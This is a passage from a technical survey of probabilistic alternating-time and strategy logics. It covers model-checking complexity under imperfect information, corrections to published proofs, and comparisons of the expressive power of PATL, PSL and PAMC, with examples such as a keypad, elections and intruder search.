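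These strategies are all *uniform*. A memoryless strategy σ for agent i is uniform if σ(s) = σ(t) whenever i cannot tell s from t. If the agent has perfect recall, its strategy must give the same choice for any two histories it cannot tell apart. An agent that knows how many steps have passed can tell the history q₁ from q₁q₂.

Belardinelli and colleagues require uniform strategies only from the coalition. Its opponents may use any strategy, including one that depends on the exact state and the whole history. A guarantee therefore also holds against opponents who know more than the coalition does.

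### Objective and subjective ability

Suppose the agent at the keypad is in q₂. Pressing b would open the door, but the agent does not know that. Whether it "can" open the door depends on the definition:

- A coalition has *objective* ability if it has a uniform strategy that works from the actual state.
- It has *subjective* ability if it has a single uniform strategy that works from every state its members consider possible.

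In q₂, a memoryless agent can objectively open the door with probability 1 by always pressing b. Subjectively, it can guarantee a probability of only 1/4, because the same strategy must also work from q₁.

The members of a coalition may consider different states possible. Belardinelli and colleagues require success from each state that at least one member considers possible. Huang, Su and Zhang, in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic of Incomplete Information and Synchronous Perfect Recall*, consider only the states that no member can rule out, as if the members had pooled their knowledge. Huang, Su and Zhang also weight these states by their probability, given what the coalition has observed.

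A covered coin shows how much the definitions can differ. The coin is heads up with probability 0.9, and the agent wins if it names the side facing up.

| Definition | Probability of winning | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| objective | 1 | name the side that is actually up |
| subjective, for every possible state | 1/2 | name either side at random |
| subjective, weighted by probability | 0.9 | say "heads" |

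The objective value describes what the agent could achieve if an outsider who sees the coin told it what to do, while the other two describe what the agent can achieve on its own. The weighted value is more useful if the probability of heads is reliable, but the value 1/2 does not depend on that probability.

With subjective ability, PATL can also express knowledge. The formula Kᵢφ means that φ is true in every state that agent i considers possible, and Belardinelli and colleagues define it as ⟨⟨i⟩⟩[false U φ]>0. Since "false" never holds, false U φ is true only if φ is true in the current state, and subjective ability requires this in every state that i considers possible. For objective ability, they add Kᵢ as a separate operator.

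One of their applications is the secrecy of votes. Agent b should have no strategy that reveals, with probability at least 2/3, whether a voted for a certain candidate:

¬⟨⟨b⟩⟩[F(K_b voted ∨ K_b ¬voted)]≥2/3.

The formula in their paper instead puts "always" before ¬K_b voted ∧ ¬K_b ¬voted, so it means that b cannot ensure that it stays ignorant. This does not protect the voter.

### Why the fixed points fail

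Model checking for ATL relies on the equation

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p = p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p.

With objective ability and deterministic memoryless strategies, the keypad is a counterexample to the equation. In q₂, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F open is true because the agent could always press b. In q₁, the agent can press a to get to q₂, so ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F open is true. But ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F open is false in q₁, because no single strategy presses a first and then b. The right side of the equation allows the agent to change its strategy after the first step, although it has no way to know when to do so.

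The equation can also fail for subjective ability. Suppose the agent cannot tell *open* from *locked*. In the state *open*, the right side is true because the door is open. The left side is false, because the agent considers *locked* possible and no strategy opens a locked door.

The least fixed point computed with objective one-step ability shows what the coalition could do if it saw the state. Over a single step, a uniform strategy can prescribe any move in the actual state, so the lack of information has no effect. For the keypad, the fixed point contains *open*, q₂ and q₁, just as it would for an agent with a working display.

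Bulling and Jamroga's alternating epistemic mu-calculus (2011) combines one-step ability under imperfect information with explicit fixed points, so it can describe agents that work out a new strategy after every step. ATL's "eventually" requires the agents to commit to one strategy for the whole run, so these formulas do not compute it under imperfect information.

### Perfect recall makes the problem undecidable

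An agent that remembers everything it has observed can always open the door with the two-key code. But when agents have unlimited memory, no program can solve the general problem of finding such strategies. Schnoor (2009), in *Probabilistic ATL With Incomplete Information*, and Huang and colleagues both prove that model checking is undecidable in this case.

Huang and colleagues show that a single agent and the goal "eventually p" are enough for undecidability. Their proof uses *probabilistic automata*, machines that read a word and move to a random next state after each letter. No algorithm can decide whether such an automaton accepts some word with probability at least λ.

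Huang and colleagues turn such an automaton into a game by letting the agent choose the letters without seeing the automaton's state. The agent also has a "stop" move, which wins if the automaton is in an accepting state and loses otherwise. Because the agent learns nothing before it stops, its strategy amounts to a fixed word followed by "stop". The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩[F win]≥λ is therefore true exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability at least λ.

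The one-agent problem is decidable without probabilities, because the agent only needs to track the set of states it may be in, and a finite game has finitely many such sets. With probabilities, the agent also needs to track how likely each state is. These probabilities can take infinitely many values, so a program can't list every situation the agent may face.

The problem becomes decidable if "next" is the only temporal operator, because a formula then covers a fixed number of steps and finitely many histories. Huang and colleagues give an algorithm in 2EXPTIME for formulas about one agent or one fixed coalition. They apply it to a search for intruders in which searchers always spot an intruder at their own position, but with probability only 1/2 at a distance of one step. The formula

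⟨⟨searchers⟩⟩[Xⁿ all spotted]≥d

expresses that the searchers can find everyone within n steps with probability at least d, since an intruder remains spotted once found. By trying different values of n and different teams, a planner can find the shortest search time or the smallest team that is sufficient.

### Deterministic agents without memory

Most later work limits agents to memoryless strategies. These can also represent strategies with bounded memory, because the model can include an agent's memory as part of the state. In the keypad example, a designer can add a bit that the agent sees and that changes after the first key. The agent can then tell q₁ from q₂ and needs no other memory. Each additional bit can double the number of states in the model.

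*Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* shows that PATL model checking with deterministic memoryless strategies is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, as it is for ATL under imperfect information. For a formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[ψ]⋈r, the algorithm guesses one move for each member of A in each group of states that member cannot tell apart. Only the opponents still have choices, so the game becomes a Markov decision process, and the algorithm can compute their best reply in polynomial time.

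Guessing the strategy is the hard part. Under perfect information, a program can improve a strategy in one state without affecting the others, but a uniform strategy must choose the same action in all states the agent cannot tell apart. At the keypad, changing the key in q₁ to a also changes it in q₂, where a is wrong.

For PATL*, Belardinelli and colleagues report that model checking with deterministic memoryless strategies is PSPACE-complete. This cannot be correct for their definition. If the coalition is empty, the formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩[ψ]≥r is true exactly when every strategy in a Markov decision process achieves ψ with probability at least r. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues point out in *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) that deciding this is already 2EXPTIME-complete. The PSPACE proof assumes that no choices remain once the coalition's strategy is fixed, but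 the opponents can still choose their actions.

A program can try each of the coalition's deterministic memoryless strategies and solve the decision process that remains. There are exponentially many strategies, so the total time remains doubly exponential, and the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. The PSPACE result does hold if the structure itself involves no chance. Schnoor likewise proves that model checking for memoryless strategies is PSPACE-complete on structures without chance and 2EXPTIME-hard on structures with it.

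Schnoor's definition also covers how a coalition agrees on its strategy. In his example, two players succeed if they pick the same number. If they cannot communicate, they can do this reliably only by agreeing on a number before the game. Schnoor therefore fixes a *strategy choice* in advance, which assigns each player a strategy for every goal and state. For a given goal, it must assign a player the same strategy in all states that look alike to that player, so that the player can tell which strategy to use.

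### Randomised agents and real arithmetic

At the keypad, randomising raised the probability of success from 0 to 1/4. But a program cannot try all randomised strategies, since there are infinitely many. Belardinelli and colleagues instead translate the question into real arithmetic, as in the method for PSL. The variables are the move probabilities and, for each state s, the probability of success r(s). They must satisfy four conditions:

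1. Each agent's move probabilities in a state are at least 0 and add up to 1.
2. A coalition member's probabilities are the same in states it cannot tell apart.
3. The probability of success from a state is the average over the possible next states.
4. The probability of success meets the threshold in the actual state or, for subjective ability, in every state the coalition considers possible.

If the agent at the keypad presses a with probability p, the third condition gives

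r(q₁) = p · r(q₂) + (1 − p) · r(locked) and r(q₂) = (1 − p) · r(open) + p · r(locked).

Since r(open) = 1 and r(locked) = 0, we get r(q₁) = p(1 − p). The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩[F open]≥d is therefore true in q₁ exactly when some p between 0 and 1 satisfies p(1 − p) ≥ d, which requires d ≤ 1/4.

In general, let x stand for the coalition's move probabilities, y for the opponents' and r for the probabilities of success. The sentence that Belardinelli and colleagues print has the form

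∃r ∃x ∀y (all four conditions).

This sentence does not express the PATL formula, for three reasons.

The order of the quantifiers fixes the probabilities of success before the opponents choose. Suppose a coalition wins with probability 0.6 if its opponent goes left and 0.8 if the opponent goes right. The coalition can guarantee a winning probability of at least 0.5, but no single number r equals both 0.6 and 0.8, so the sentence is false.

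The quantifier ∀y also ranges over all real numbers, including negative ones. The first condition requires every y to be a valid set of probabilities, so it fails for some y whenever there is an opponent.

Finally, the equations can have several solutions. At the keypad, *locked* leads only to itself, so its equation is r(locked) = r(locked), which any number satisfies. If r(locked) is 1, the other equations give r(q₁) = 1 for every p. The sentence would then be true for the threshold 1, although the agent succeeds with probability at most 1/4.

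A correct translation uses the fact that the true probabilities of success are the *least non-negative solution* of the equations. Let V(x) state that x is a valid uniform strategy for the coalition, and W(y) that y is a valid strategy for its opponents. For a goal p₁ U p₂, let E(x, y, r) state that

- r(s) = 1 if p₂ is true in s,
- r(s) = 0 if neither p₁ nor p₂ is true in s, and
- r(s) = Σₘ x(s, m) · y(s, m) · Σ T(s, m)(s′) · r(s′) in all other states.

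Here x(s, m) and y(s, m) are the probabilities that the coalition and its opponents make their parts of the joint move m. T(s, m)(s′) is the probability that m leads from s to s′, and the inner sum runs over all s′. For the threshold ≥d and objective ability in state s, the repaired sentence is

∃x (V(x) ∧ ∀y ∀r ((W(y) ∧ r ≥ 0 ∧ E(x, y, r)) → r(s) ≥ d)).

The sentence does not need to single out the least solution. If the least solution meets the threshold, so do all the others, and if it doesn't, it is itself a counterexample. The threshold >d works in the same way. For ≤d, some non-negative solution must be at or below d, since the least one is then at most d too:

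∃x (V(x) ∧ ∀y (W(y) → ∃r (r ≥ 0 ∧ E(x, y, r) ∧ r(s) ≤ d))).

For subjective ability, the same x must meet the threshold in every state the coalition considers possible. A goal with "release" reduces to one with "until", as in ordinary PATL.

y only needs to range over memoryless strategies, because the opponents of a memoryless coalition have a memoryless best reply for these goals. The number of alternations between ∃ and ∀ does not depend on the size of the model. An algorithm for real arithmetic can decide such sentences in exponential time, so PATL model checking for randomised memoryless strategies is in EXPTIME.

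Belardinelli and colleagues prove a tighter upper bound, PSPACE, for formulas whose coalitions are either empty or contain all agents. The coalition of all agents has no opponents, so the proof uses a sentence with only ∃ quantifiers. This sentence must also exclude false solutions. To exclude them, a program can first guess which moves have positive probability, then find the states from which the goal cannot be reached and set r to 0 there. The remaining equations have only one solution, so the PSPACE bound holds.

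### How hard the randomised case must be

Belardinelli and colleagues also prove that the randomised problem is Δ₂ᴾ-hard, so it is at least as hard as the deterministic one. The proof assumes that if a randomised strategy succeeds with probability 1, so does every deterministic strategy it may produce. This is true if the outcome is settled after a bounded number of steps, because every sequence of moves with positive probability must then succeed.

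The assumption can fail in games with loops. Suppose a wrong key has no effect instead of locking the door. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose each key opens the door with probability 1, because it will eventually press a in q₁ and later b in q₂. But an agent that always presses the same key never opens it. The hardness proof therefore works only if its models contain no such loops.

A result that Berthon and colleagues cite is separate evidence that randomising makes the problem harder. Deciding whether a single agent with a fixed amount of memory can reach a goal with at least a given probability is NP-complete with deterministic strategies and ∃ℝ-complete with randomised ones. PATL with randomised memoryless strategies is therefore ∃ℝ-hard.

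The next table summarises the results for imperfect information, with the correction for PATL*.

| Strategies of the coalition | PATL | PATL* |
|---|---|---|
| perfect recall | undecidable | undecidable |
| memoryless and deterministic | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| memoryless and randomised | ∃ℝ-hard, in EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME-hard |

Belardinelli and colleagues leave the last entry open and suggest 2EXPTIME as a possible upper bound.

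### Strategies short enough to write down

A strategy with unlimited memory may be too complicated for a person or a small device to carry out, but a memoryless one may be too simple for the task. Berthon and colleagues study a compromise called *natural strategies*, which are lists of rules, each with a condition and an action or a distribution over actions. The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. Conditions refer to propositions rather than states, so an agent cannot tell apart two states in which the same propositions hold.

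Without recall, a condition describes only the current state. With recall, it is a *regular expression*, a pattern that the whole history must match. The following strategy opens the door with the two-key code:

1. If the history consists of one state, press a.
2. Otherwise, press b.

The complexity of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions. Berthon and colleagues write the first condition as ⊤, which matches any single state, and the second as ⊤*, which matches any history. The strategy therefore has complexity 3.

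NatPATL adds a complexity limit k to the coalition operator, which applies to each member's strategy. In the keypad example, the formula saying that the agent can open the door with probability 1 is true for k = 3 and false for k = 2. With only two symbols, the agent's strategy can contain just one rule, which must cover every history, so the highest probability of opening the door that it can guarantee is 1/4.

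One example is a voter who has to scan a ballot, enter a vote, check a signature and then confirm or cancel. Seven short rules describe the procedure. A NatPATL formula can express that the voter has a strategy of complexity at most k that eventually reveals whether the signature is correct, with probability at least 0.9. If only a very long strategy achieves this, the system may be secure in theory but too difficult for voters to use.

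The published complexity results are the same with and without recall.

| Logic | Deterministic natural strategies | Randomised natural strategies |
|---|---|---|
| NatPATL | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | in EXPSPACE |
| NatPATL* | 2EXPTIME-hard, in 2NEXPTIME | in 3EXPSPACE |

The class 2NEXPTIME is the nondeterministic counterpart of 2EXPTIME. For randomised strategies, the proofs extend the translation from PSL to real arithmetic.

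For strategies with recall, the definition of NatPATL does not match the proofs. The definition restricts the opponents to natural strategies of any length, while the proofs let them see the exact state. Under the definition as printed, model checking would be undecidable. In the game built from a probabilistic automaton, an opponent that sees nothing can play any finite word by using a long enough list of rules. Deciding whether the empty coalition can keep the probability of acceptance below λ would therefore require deciding whether any word is accepted with probability at least λ, which is undecidable. Letting the opponents use any strategy, as Belardinelli and colleagues do, removes this problem.

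The Δ₂ᴾ proof also assumes that fixing a strategy leaves a Markov decision process of polynomial size. With recall, the process must keep track of which patterns the history matches. Berthon and colleagues themselves note that a machine that does this can be exponentially larger than the list of rules. The proof therefore has a gap for strategies with recall, but not for memoryless ones.

### Adding clocks

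In many systems, the length of time between steps matters. *Probabilistic Timed ATL* (Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) defines a logic, PTATL, in which goals have deadlines and time is continuous. Each agent has its own local states, actions and clocks. Agents move at different times unless they share an action, and each agent's strategy depends only on its local state.

The example is an election in which a voter can vote by post, online or at a polling station. Each method has its own time window and its own risk that someone coerces the voter into choosing a different candidate.

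| Method | Time window for voting | Probability of voting freely |
|---|---|---|
| post | 1 to 7 | 0.9 |
| online | 6 to 9 | 0.6 |
| polling station | 10 to 11 | 0.99 |

With a deadline of 8, the formula ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩[F voted for 1]≥0.8 means that the voter can vote for candidate 1 by then with probability at least 0.8. The polling station is the safest method but opens too late, and voting online is too risky. Only a postal vote meets both the deadline and the probability requirement.

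PTATL model checking is PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME for deterministic strategies. For randomised strategies, the upper bound is 2EXPTIME, or EXPTIME if the number of clocks and deadlines is fixed. The proof of this upper bound divides the possible clock values into finitely many regions and then uses the translation to real arithmetic by Belardinelli and colleagues, so it also depends on the repaired version of that translation. Satisfiability is undecidable for PTATL because it is already undecidable for the timed version of CTL.

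Jamroga and colleagues checked the election with two existing tools. They first left out the probabilities and used IMITATOR, a model checker for timed systems, to find all deterministic strategies that can meet the deadline. These are voting by post and voting online. They then used PRISM to compute each strategy's probability of success, which is 0.9 for post and 0.6 for online.

However, their algorithm uses PRISM to compute the *maximum* probability over all choices the strategy leaves open. This assumes that the other agents and the timing favour the voter. For a threshold such as ≥0.8, PTATL requires the voter to reach that probability whatever the others do, so the algorithm should use the minimum. The experiments therefore show that a postal vote can succeed with probability 0.9, but not that the voter can guarantee that probability.

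The next table gives some of their running times in seconds. The tools ran on a PC with 64 GB of memory and could use half of it.

| Voters | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 45.3 | 302.8 |
| 4 | 40.3 | 181.2 | 854.2 | 8,107.4 |
| 5 | 344.6 | 3,647.2 | out of memory | out of memory |
| 6 | 7,177.0 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

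Adding a voter requires much more computation than adding a candidate, because each voter is another component that can act at different times from the rest, whereas a candidate adds only a few transitions. The experiments cover only deterministic strategies, because neither tool can search for randomised ones in a timed model.

### Larger systems and uncertain probabilities

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a general way to avoid modelling the whole system. An engineer checks one component under an assumption about the others, and separately checks that the others satisfy it. In the election, the assumption could be that the authority sends every postal ballot on time. A program could then check the voter's strategy without modelling all the other voters.

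In a probabilistic model, the engineer must account for the risk that the assumption fails. Suppose the ballot arrives on time with probability at least 0.95, and the probability that it arrives on time but the voter still fails is at most 0.1. The voter then succeeds with probability at least 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, even if the two events are not independent.

All the methods above also take the probabilities in the model as exact, although in practice they often come from measurements. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* deals with agents with bounded memory in systems whose probabilities are uncertain. Suppose each correct key at the keypad registers with a probability known only to lie between 0.9 and 0.95, and a key that fails to register locks the door. An agent with one bit of memory can then guarantee success with probability 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. If both probabilities were exactly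 0.95, it would succeed with probability about 0.90. The agent would therefore meet a threshold of 0.85 at the upper end of the range, but it cannot guarantee doing so across the whole range.

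## Which logic can say what

Whether one logic is more expressive than another depends on which models are considered and which strategies the agents may use. Two formulas can have the same truth value in every game without chance but differ in some games with chance.

| Logics | Models | Strategies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC and PAMC | game structures without chance | deterministic in AMC, randomised in PAMC | every AMC formula has a PAMC equivalent |
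| PATL* and PSL | stochastic game structures | the same class in both logics | PSL is strictly more expressive |
| PATL and PAMC | stochastic game structures | any class | incomparable |
| PATL and PAMC | turn-based structures without chance | any class | PAMC is strictly more expressive |
| PSL and PAMC | stochastic game structures | any class | incomparable |

### From AMC to PAMC

The translation starts from AMC formulas in which "not" applies only to propositions. Such formulas need a second operator, ⟦A⟧X φ, which means that A cannot prevent φ in the next step. Zhang and colleagues translate the two operators differently and leave the rest of the formula, including the fixed points, unchanged.

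| AMC | PAMC |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[X φ]≥1 |
| ⟦A⟧X φ | ⟦A⟧[X φ]>0 |

In the first row, the coalition gains nothing from randomising, because every joint move that its strategies may produce must also force φ.

The second row follows by negation. A cannot prevent φ exactly when A cannot force "not φ". In PAMC this is ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩[X ¬φ]≥1, which is equivalent to ⟦A⟧[X φ]>0.

The pursuit game shows why the second threshold cannot be "at least 1". In *free*, the AMC formula ⟦evader⟧X caught is true, because the pursuer has a matching reply to either of the evader's moves. The PAMC formula ⟦evader⟧[X caught]≥1 is false, because no reply is certain to catch an evader that chooses its move by tossing a coin. But some reply always has a positive chance of catching the evader, so ⟦evader⟧[X caught]>0 is true.

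The translation is exact only when transitions involve no chance, because the joint move then determines a single next state. If a fair coin decides whether p holds next, whatever the agents do, the two formulas differ. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, ⟦A⟧X p requires a reply after which every possible outcome satisfies p, so it would be false here, while its translation ⟦A⟧[X p]>0 is true.

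Every ATL* formula has an AMC equivalent, so PAMC can express everything in ATL* on structures without chance. But adding "≥1" to an ATL formula does not always give an equivalent PATL formula, as "eventually caught" in the pursuit game shows.

### From PATL* to PSL

PSL can express the PATL* operator with quantifiers over strategies, as *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* explains. If A consists of agents 1 to k out of n, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[ψ]⋈r becomes

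∃x₁…∃xₖ.∀xₖ₊₁…∀xₙ. Pβ(ψ′) ⋈ r.

The binding β gives strategy xᵢ to agent i, and ψ′ is the translation of ψ. Every nested coalition operator gets new variables. For example, the PATL formula ⟨⟨player⟩⟩[G(¬stop ∧ ⟨⟨player⟩⟩[F stop]>0)]>0 becomes

∃x. Pₓ(G(¬stop ∧ ∃y. Pᵧ(F stop) > 0)) > 0.

The inner quantifier lets the player switch strategies, as PATL does.

A formula and its translation must use the same class of strategies. For example, the robot either cleans or delivers and then returns to its starting state. With perfect recall it can clean first and deliver second, so ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩[X clean ∧ XXX delivered]≥1 is true. If the variables in the PSL formula range only over memoryless strategies, the robot cleans with the same probability p each time. It succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so the translated formula is false.

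Memory can also affect whether a formula with the simple goals of PATL is true. In hide-or-run, ⟨⟨thrower⟩⟩[F home]<1 is true only because the thrower may use unlimited memory. The algorithm for memoryless PSL therefore does not decide PATL* for agents with perfect recall. The undecidability of PSL with unlimited memory does not imply that PATL* is undecidable either, because formulas translated from PATL* into PSL never use an outer strategy in an inner probability.

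PSL cannot be translated back into PATL*. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* reports that it is widely believed that earlier logics without special operators cannot express Nash equilibria. A small Markov chain proves that PATL* cannot express a simpler property, the comparison of two probabilities. From its starting state, the chain moves to a p-state with probability a, to a q-state with probability b, and otherwise to a state with neither. It then stays in the state it reached. The PSL formula P(X p) ≤ P(X q) is true at the start exactly when a ≤ b.

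At the start, the probability of any PATL* goal is a sum of some of the numbers a, b and 1 − a − b. A given formula compares these sums with finitely many constants. We can choose a = b so that none of the sums, apart from 0 and 1, equals any of the constants. Raising a by a small enough amount then makes a ≤ b false without changing the formula's truth value.

### Why PATL and PAMC are incomparable

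Zhang and colleagues compare PATL and PAMC on Markov chains, where PATL has the same expressive power as PCTL and PAMC the same as PμTL. Formulas that are equivalent on all stochastic game structures are also equivalent on all Markov chains. To show that neither PATL nor PAMC can express everything the other can, it is therefore enough to find a PμTL formula with no PCTL equivalent and a PCTL formula with no PμTL equivalent. Players have no choices in a Markov chain, so the result holds whichever strategies the logics allow.

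Liu, Song and colleagues (2015), in *A Simple Probabilistic Extension of Modal Mu-calculus*, give one formula for each direction. The first is

νZ.(a ∧ [X Z]≥0.5).

They compare two chains for every number n. The first chain has n states in a row where a is true, followed by a final state where a is false. The second chain is the same except that its first state loops back to itself with probability 1/2. The next table shows the computation for n = 3, with each state numbered by its distance from the end.

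| Round | States left without the loop | States left with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| start | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | none | 3 |

The formula is therefore false at the start of the first chain and true at the start of the second. A PCTL formula whose temporal operators are nested at most N deep has the same truth value at both starts if n is greater than N. Without temporal operators, a formula's truth depends only on whether a is true now. Each level of nesting can distinguish one more state near the end, but all a-states further away still satisfy the same formulas. Both chains pass through those states and reach the end with probability 1, so the loop affects only how long this takes. Since every PCTL formula has a finite nesting depth, none is equivalent to the PμTL formula.

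Liu and colleagues state the bound as n ≥ N, which is off by one. For n = 1, the formula [X ¬a]≥1 is true in the first chain and false in the second. The error does not affect the proof, which needs only one suitable n for each formula.

Their practical example is an attacker who guesses passwords at random and has to wait after three wrong guesses. The attacker eventually succeeds with probability 1 however long the password is, so [F attacked]≥1 is true even for a very long one. If there are m possible passwords, the formula νZ.(¬attacked ∧ [X Z]≥p) with p = (m − 3)/(m − 2) limits the risk of each guess instead. The example is less convincing than the proof, because PCTL can also limit this risk:

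[G(attacked ∨ [X ¬attacked]≥p)]≥1.

This formula requires the limit in every reachable state, so it is not equivalent to the PμTL formula on all chains. But for the password system, it expresses what a designer would want to know.

The formula for the other direction is [F a]≥0.5. This time the chain's starting state returns to itself with probability x, moves to a dead end with probability y, and moves to an a-state with probability z. The dead end and the a-state each loop forever. The chain reaches a with probability z/(y + z), so the formula is true exactly when z ≥ y.

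Suppose x is 0.95 and every threshold in a PμTL formula is either 0, 1 or between 0.1 and 0.9. The next state satisfies a subformula φ with probability at least 0.95 if φ is true at the start, and at most 0.05 if it is false there, so the exact values of y and z don't affect the comparison with a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. For the thresholds 0 and 1, it matters only which of the three states satisfy φ. Fixed points don't change this, because in a three-state chain they can be written out in at most three rounds.

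The PμTL formula therefore has the same truth value for y = 0.01 and z = 0.04 as for y = 0.04 and z = 0.01, but the probability of reaching a is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. For a formula with thresholds closer to 0 or 1, the same argument works with a larger x. Liu and colleagues note that both separations also hold if any other number strictly between 0 and 1 replaces 0.5.

The result changes if the models are turn-based structures without chance, where PAMC is strictly more expressive than PATL. These games are determined, so every PATL formula reduces to an ATL formula and has an equivalent in PAMC. PAMC can also require p to hold after every even number of steps, which PATL cannot express.

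*Tractable Probabilistic mu-Calculus That Expresses Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Castro, Kilmurray and Piterman, 2015) defines a richer calculus that covers both kinds of property. It can express all of PCTL and PCTL*, which extends PCTL to arbitrary linear-time goals. Liu and colleagues point out that it also contains PμTL. Model checking on finite models is in NP ∩ co-NP. But because the calculus contains PCTL, its satisfiability problem is undecidable, so it loses the main advantage of PμTL.

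### Reaching a goal with probability 1

The proof that PμTL cannot express [F a]≥0.5 does not apply to the thresholds 0 and 1. On finite Markov chains, Liu and colleagues translate every PCTL formula that uses only these two thresholds into PμTL.

| PCTL | PμTL, on finite chains |
|---|---|
| [F a]>0 | μZ.(a ∨ [X Z]>0) |
| [G a]≥1 | νZ.(a ∧ [X Z]≥1) |
| [F a]≥1 | νY.(a ∨ (μZ.(a ∨ [X Z]>0) ∧ [X Y]≥1)) |
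| [G a]>0 | μY.(a ∧ (νZ.(a ∧ [X Z]≥1) ∨ [X Y]>0)) |

The third formula has the same shape as the one for the pursuer's eventual success. Its outer fixed point keeps a state if *a* is already true there, or if *a* is possible and every next state is also kept.

Suppose a finite chain has k states and its smallest positive transition probability is q. From any state in the set, some path reaches a within k steps, and this path has probability at least qᵏ. If the chain does not reach a in those k steps, it is still in the set and again has probability at least qᵏ of reaching a in the next k. The probability of not reaching a within jk steps is therefore at most (1 − qᵏ)ʲ, which approaches 0 as j grows, so the chain reaches a with probability 1.

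Conversely, in every state that reaches a with probability 1, either a is true, or a can be reached and every next state also reaches a with probability 1. The set of these states therefore satisfies the condition in the outer fixed point. Since the greatest fixed point is the largest set that satisfies it, it contains all these states.

The argument depends on the chain being finite. Suppose an infinite chain has states 1, 2, 3, …, and moves from state i to state a with probability 1/2ⁱ and otherwise to state i + 1. The chain can always reach a, so the PμTL formula is true. But with probability 1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · …, or about 0.29, it never does.

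In games, the translation fails even with a single agent. The climber from the earlier example can wait in camp or make a risky attempt that ends on the summit or in a fatal fall, each with probability 1/2. We can add a second camp with the same two moves and a guided attempt, which reaches the summit with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns the climber to the second camp. From the second camp, the climber can reach the summit with probability 1 by repeating the guided attempt. From the first camp, the highest possible probability is 1/2.

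No PAMC formula can distinguish the two camps if the same propositions are true in both. The next table gives the highest probability with which the climber can make the next state belong to a given set.

| Next state | First camp | Second camp |
|---|---|---|
| a camp | 1 | 1 |
| the summit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a fall | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a camp or the summit | 1 | 1 |
| a camp or a fall | 1 | 1 |
| the summit or a fall | 1 | 1 |

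The lowest probabilities also agree, because the lowest probability for a set is 1 minus the highest for its complement. If φ has the same truth value in both camps, so does every one-step formula about φ. This holds in every round of a fixed-point computation, so every PAMC formula has the same truth value in both camps. PAMC therefore cannot express ⟨⟨climber⟩⟩[F summit]≥1, even though PμTL can express the corresponding property of finite chains.

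The guided attempt has an advantage because the same move avoids a fall and may reach the summit. PAMC can require that there be a move that avoids a fall and a move that may reach the summit, but it can't require that they be the same move. Simultaneous moves add another difficulty, because a move may make progress against one of the opponent's moves but not another, as hiding does in hide-or-run.

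Zhang and Pang discuss reaching p with probability 1 in PAMu, the calculus whose formulas describe probability distributions. In their example, a chain moves from s₀ to a p-state with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays in s₀. The PAMu formula μZ.(p ∨ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Z) is false in s₀ because no finite number of steps guarantees reaching p. The PμTL formula for [F p]≥1 is true there because it requires only that p remain possible.

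Zhang and Pang conclude that PAMu cannot express reaching p with probability 1, but they consider only the closest formula. They also note that PAMu can express reaching p with probability at least α for any α below 1. Their proofs use infinite conjunctions, and the conjunction of these formulas over all α below 1 would be true in s₀. It would still not be a general translation for games, because in hide-or-run it would be true for the runner, who cannot get home with probability 1.

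### Where PSL stands to PAMC

No published comparison of PSL and PAMC seems to exist. Berthon and colleagues cite both logics without relating them. A translation in either direction would face an obvious obstacle. PSL has no fixed points with which to repeat a one-step test, and PAMC cannot apply two conditions to the same strategy. For instance, PSL can require a single move that is both safe and promising:

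∃x.∀y. (P⟨x,y⟩(X safe) ≥ 1 ∧ P⟨x,y⟩(X goal) > 0).

The results above imply that PSL and PAMC are incomparable. PSL can express [F a]≥0.5 on Markov chains because it contains PATL, but PAMC cannot.

Conversely, PAMC can express a property that PSL cannot. The PAMC formula νZ.(p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X Z), with the threshold ≥1 on both operators, requires p after every even number of steps. In a structure with only one path, strategies make no difference and every probability is 0 or 1, so any comparison of PSL terms depends only on which of finitely many goals the path satisfies. A PSL formula therefore amounts to a combination of "next" and "until", which cannot express this property.

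PSL also has no equivalent of νZ.(a ∧ [X Z]≥0.5). In the chains with and without a loop, any goal that PSL can express has probability 0 or 1 at the first state. This probability is the same in both chains once n is large enough, because a PSL formula can count only a fixed number of steps. PSL's arithmetic cannot distinguish the chains either, since it combines the same numbers in both. As with PATL and PAMC, these examples are Markov chains, so restricting PSL to memoryless strategies would not change the result.

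### Telling two models apart

Berthon and colleagues distinguish between expressive and distinguishing power. Logic A is at least as *distinguishing* as logic B if, whenever some formula of B is true in only one of two models, some formula of A is also true in only one of them. This is a weaker requirement than being at least as expressive, because the formula of A may be different for each pair of models.

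For example, PμTL can distinguish the chain with y = 0.01 and z = 0.04 from the one with these two values swapped, because [X a]≥0.03 is true only in the first. But every such formula has a different truth value from [F a]≥0.5 in some other chains.

On finite game structures, PATL is strictly more distinguishing than PAMC, even though the two are incomparable in expressive power. If a PAMC formula separates two finite structures, unfolding its fixed points as many times as the larger structure has states gives a PATL formula, with only one-step operators, that still separates them. PATL also separates some finite structures that PAMC cannot.

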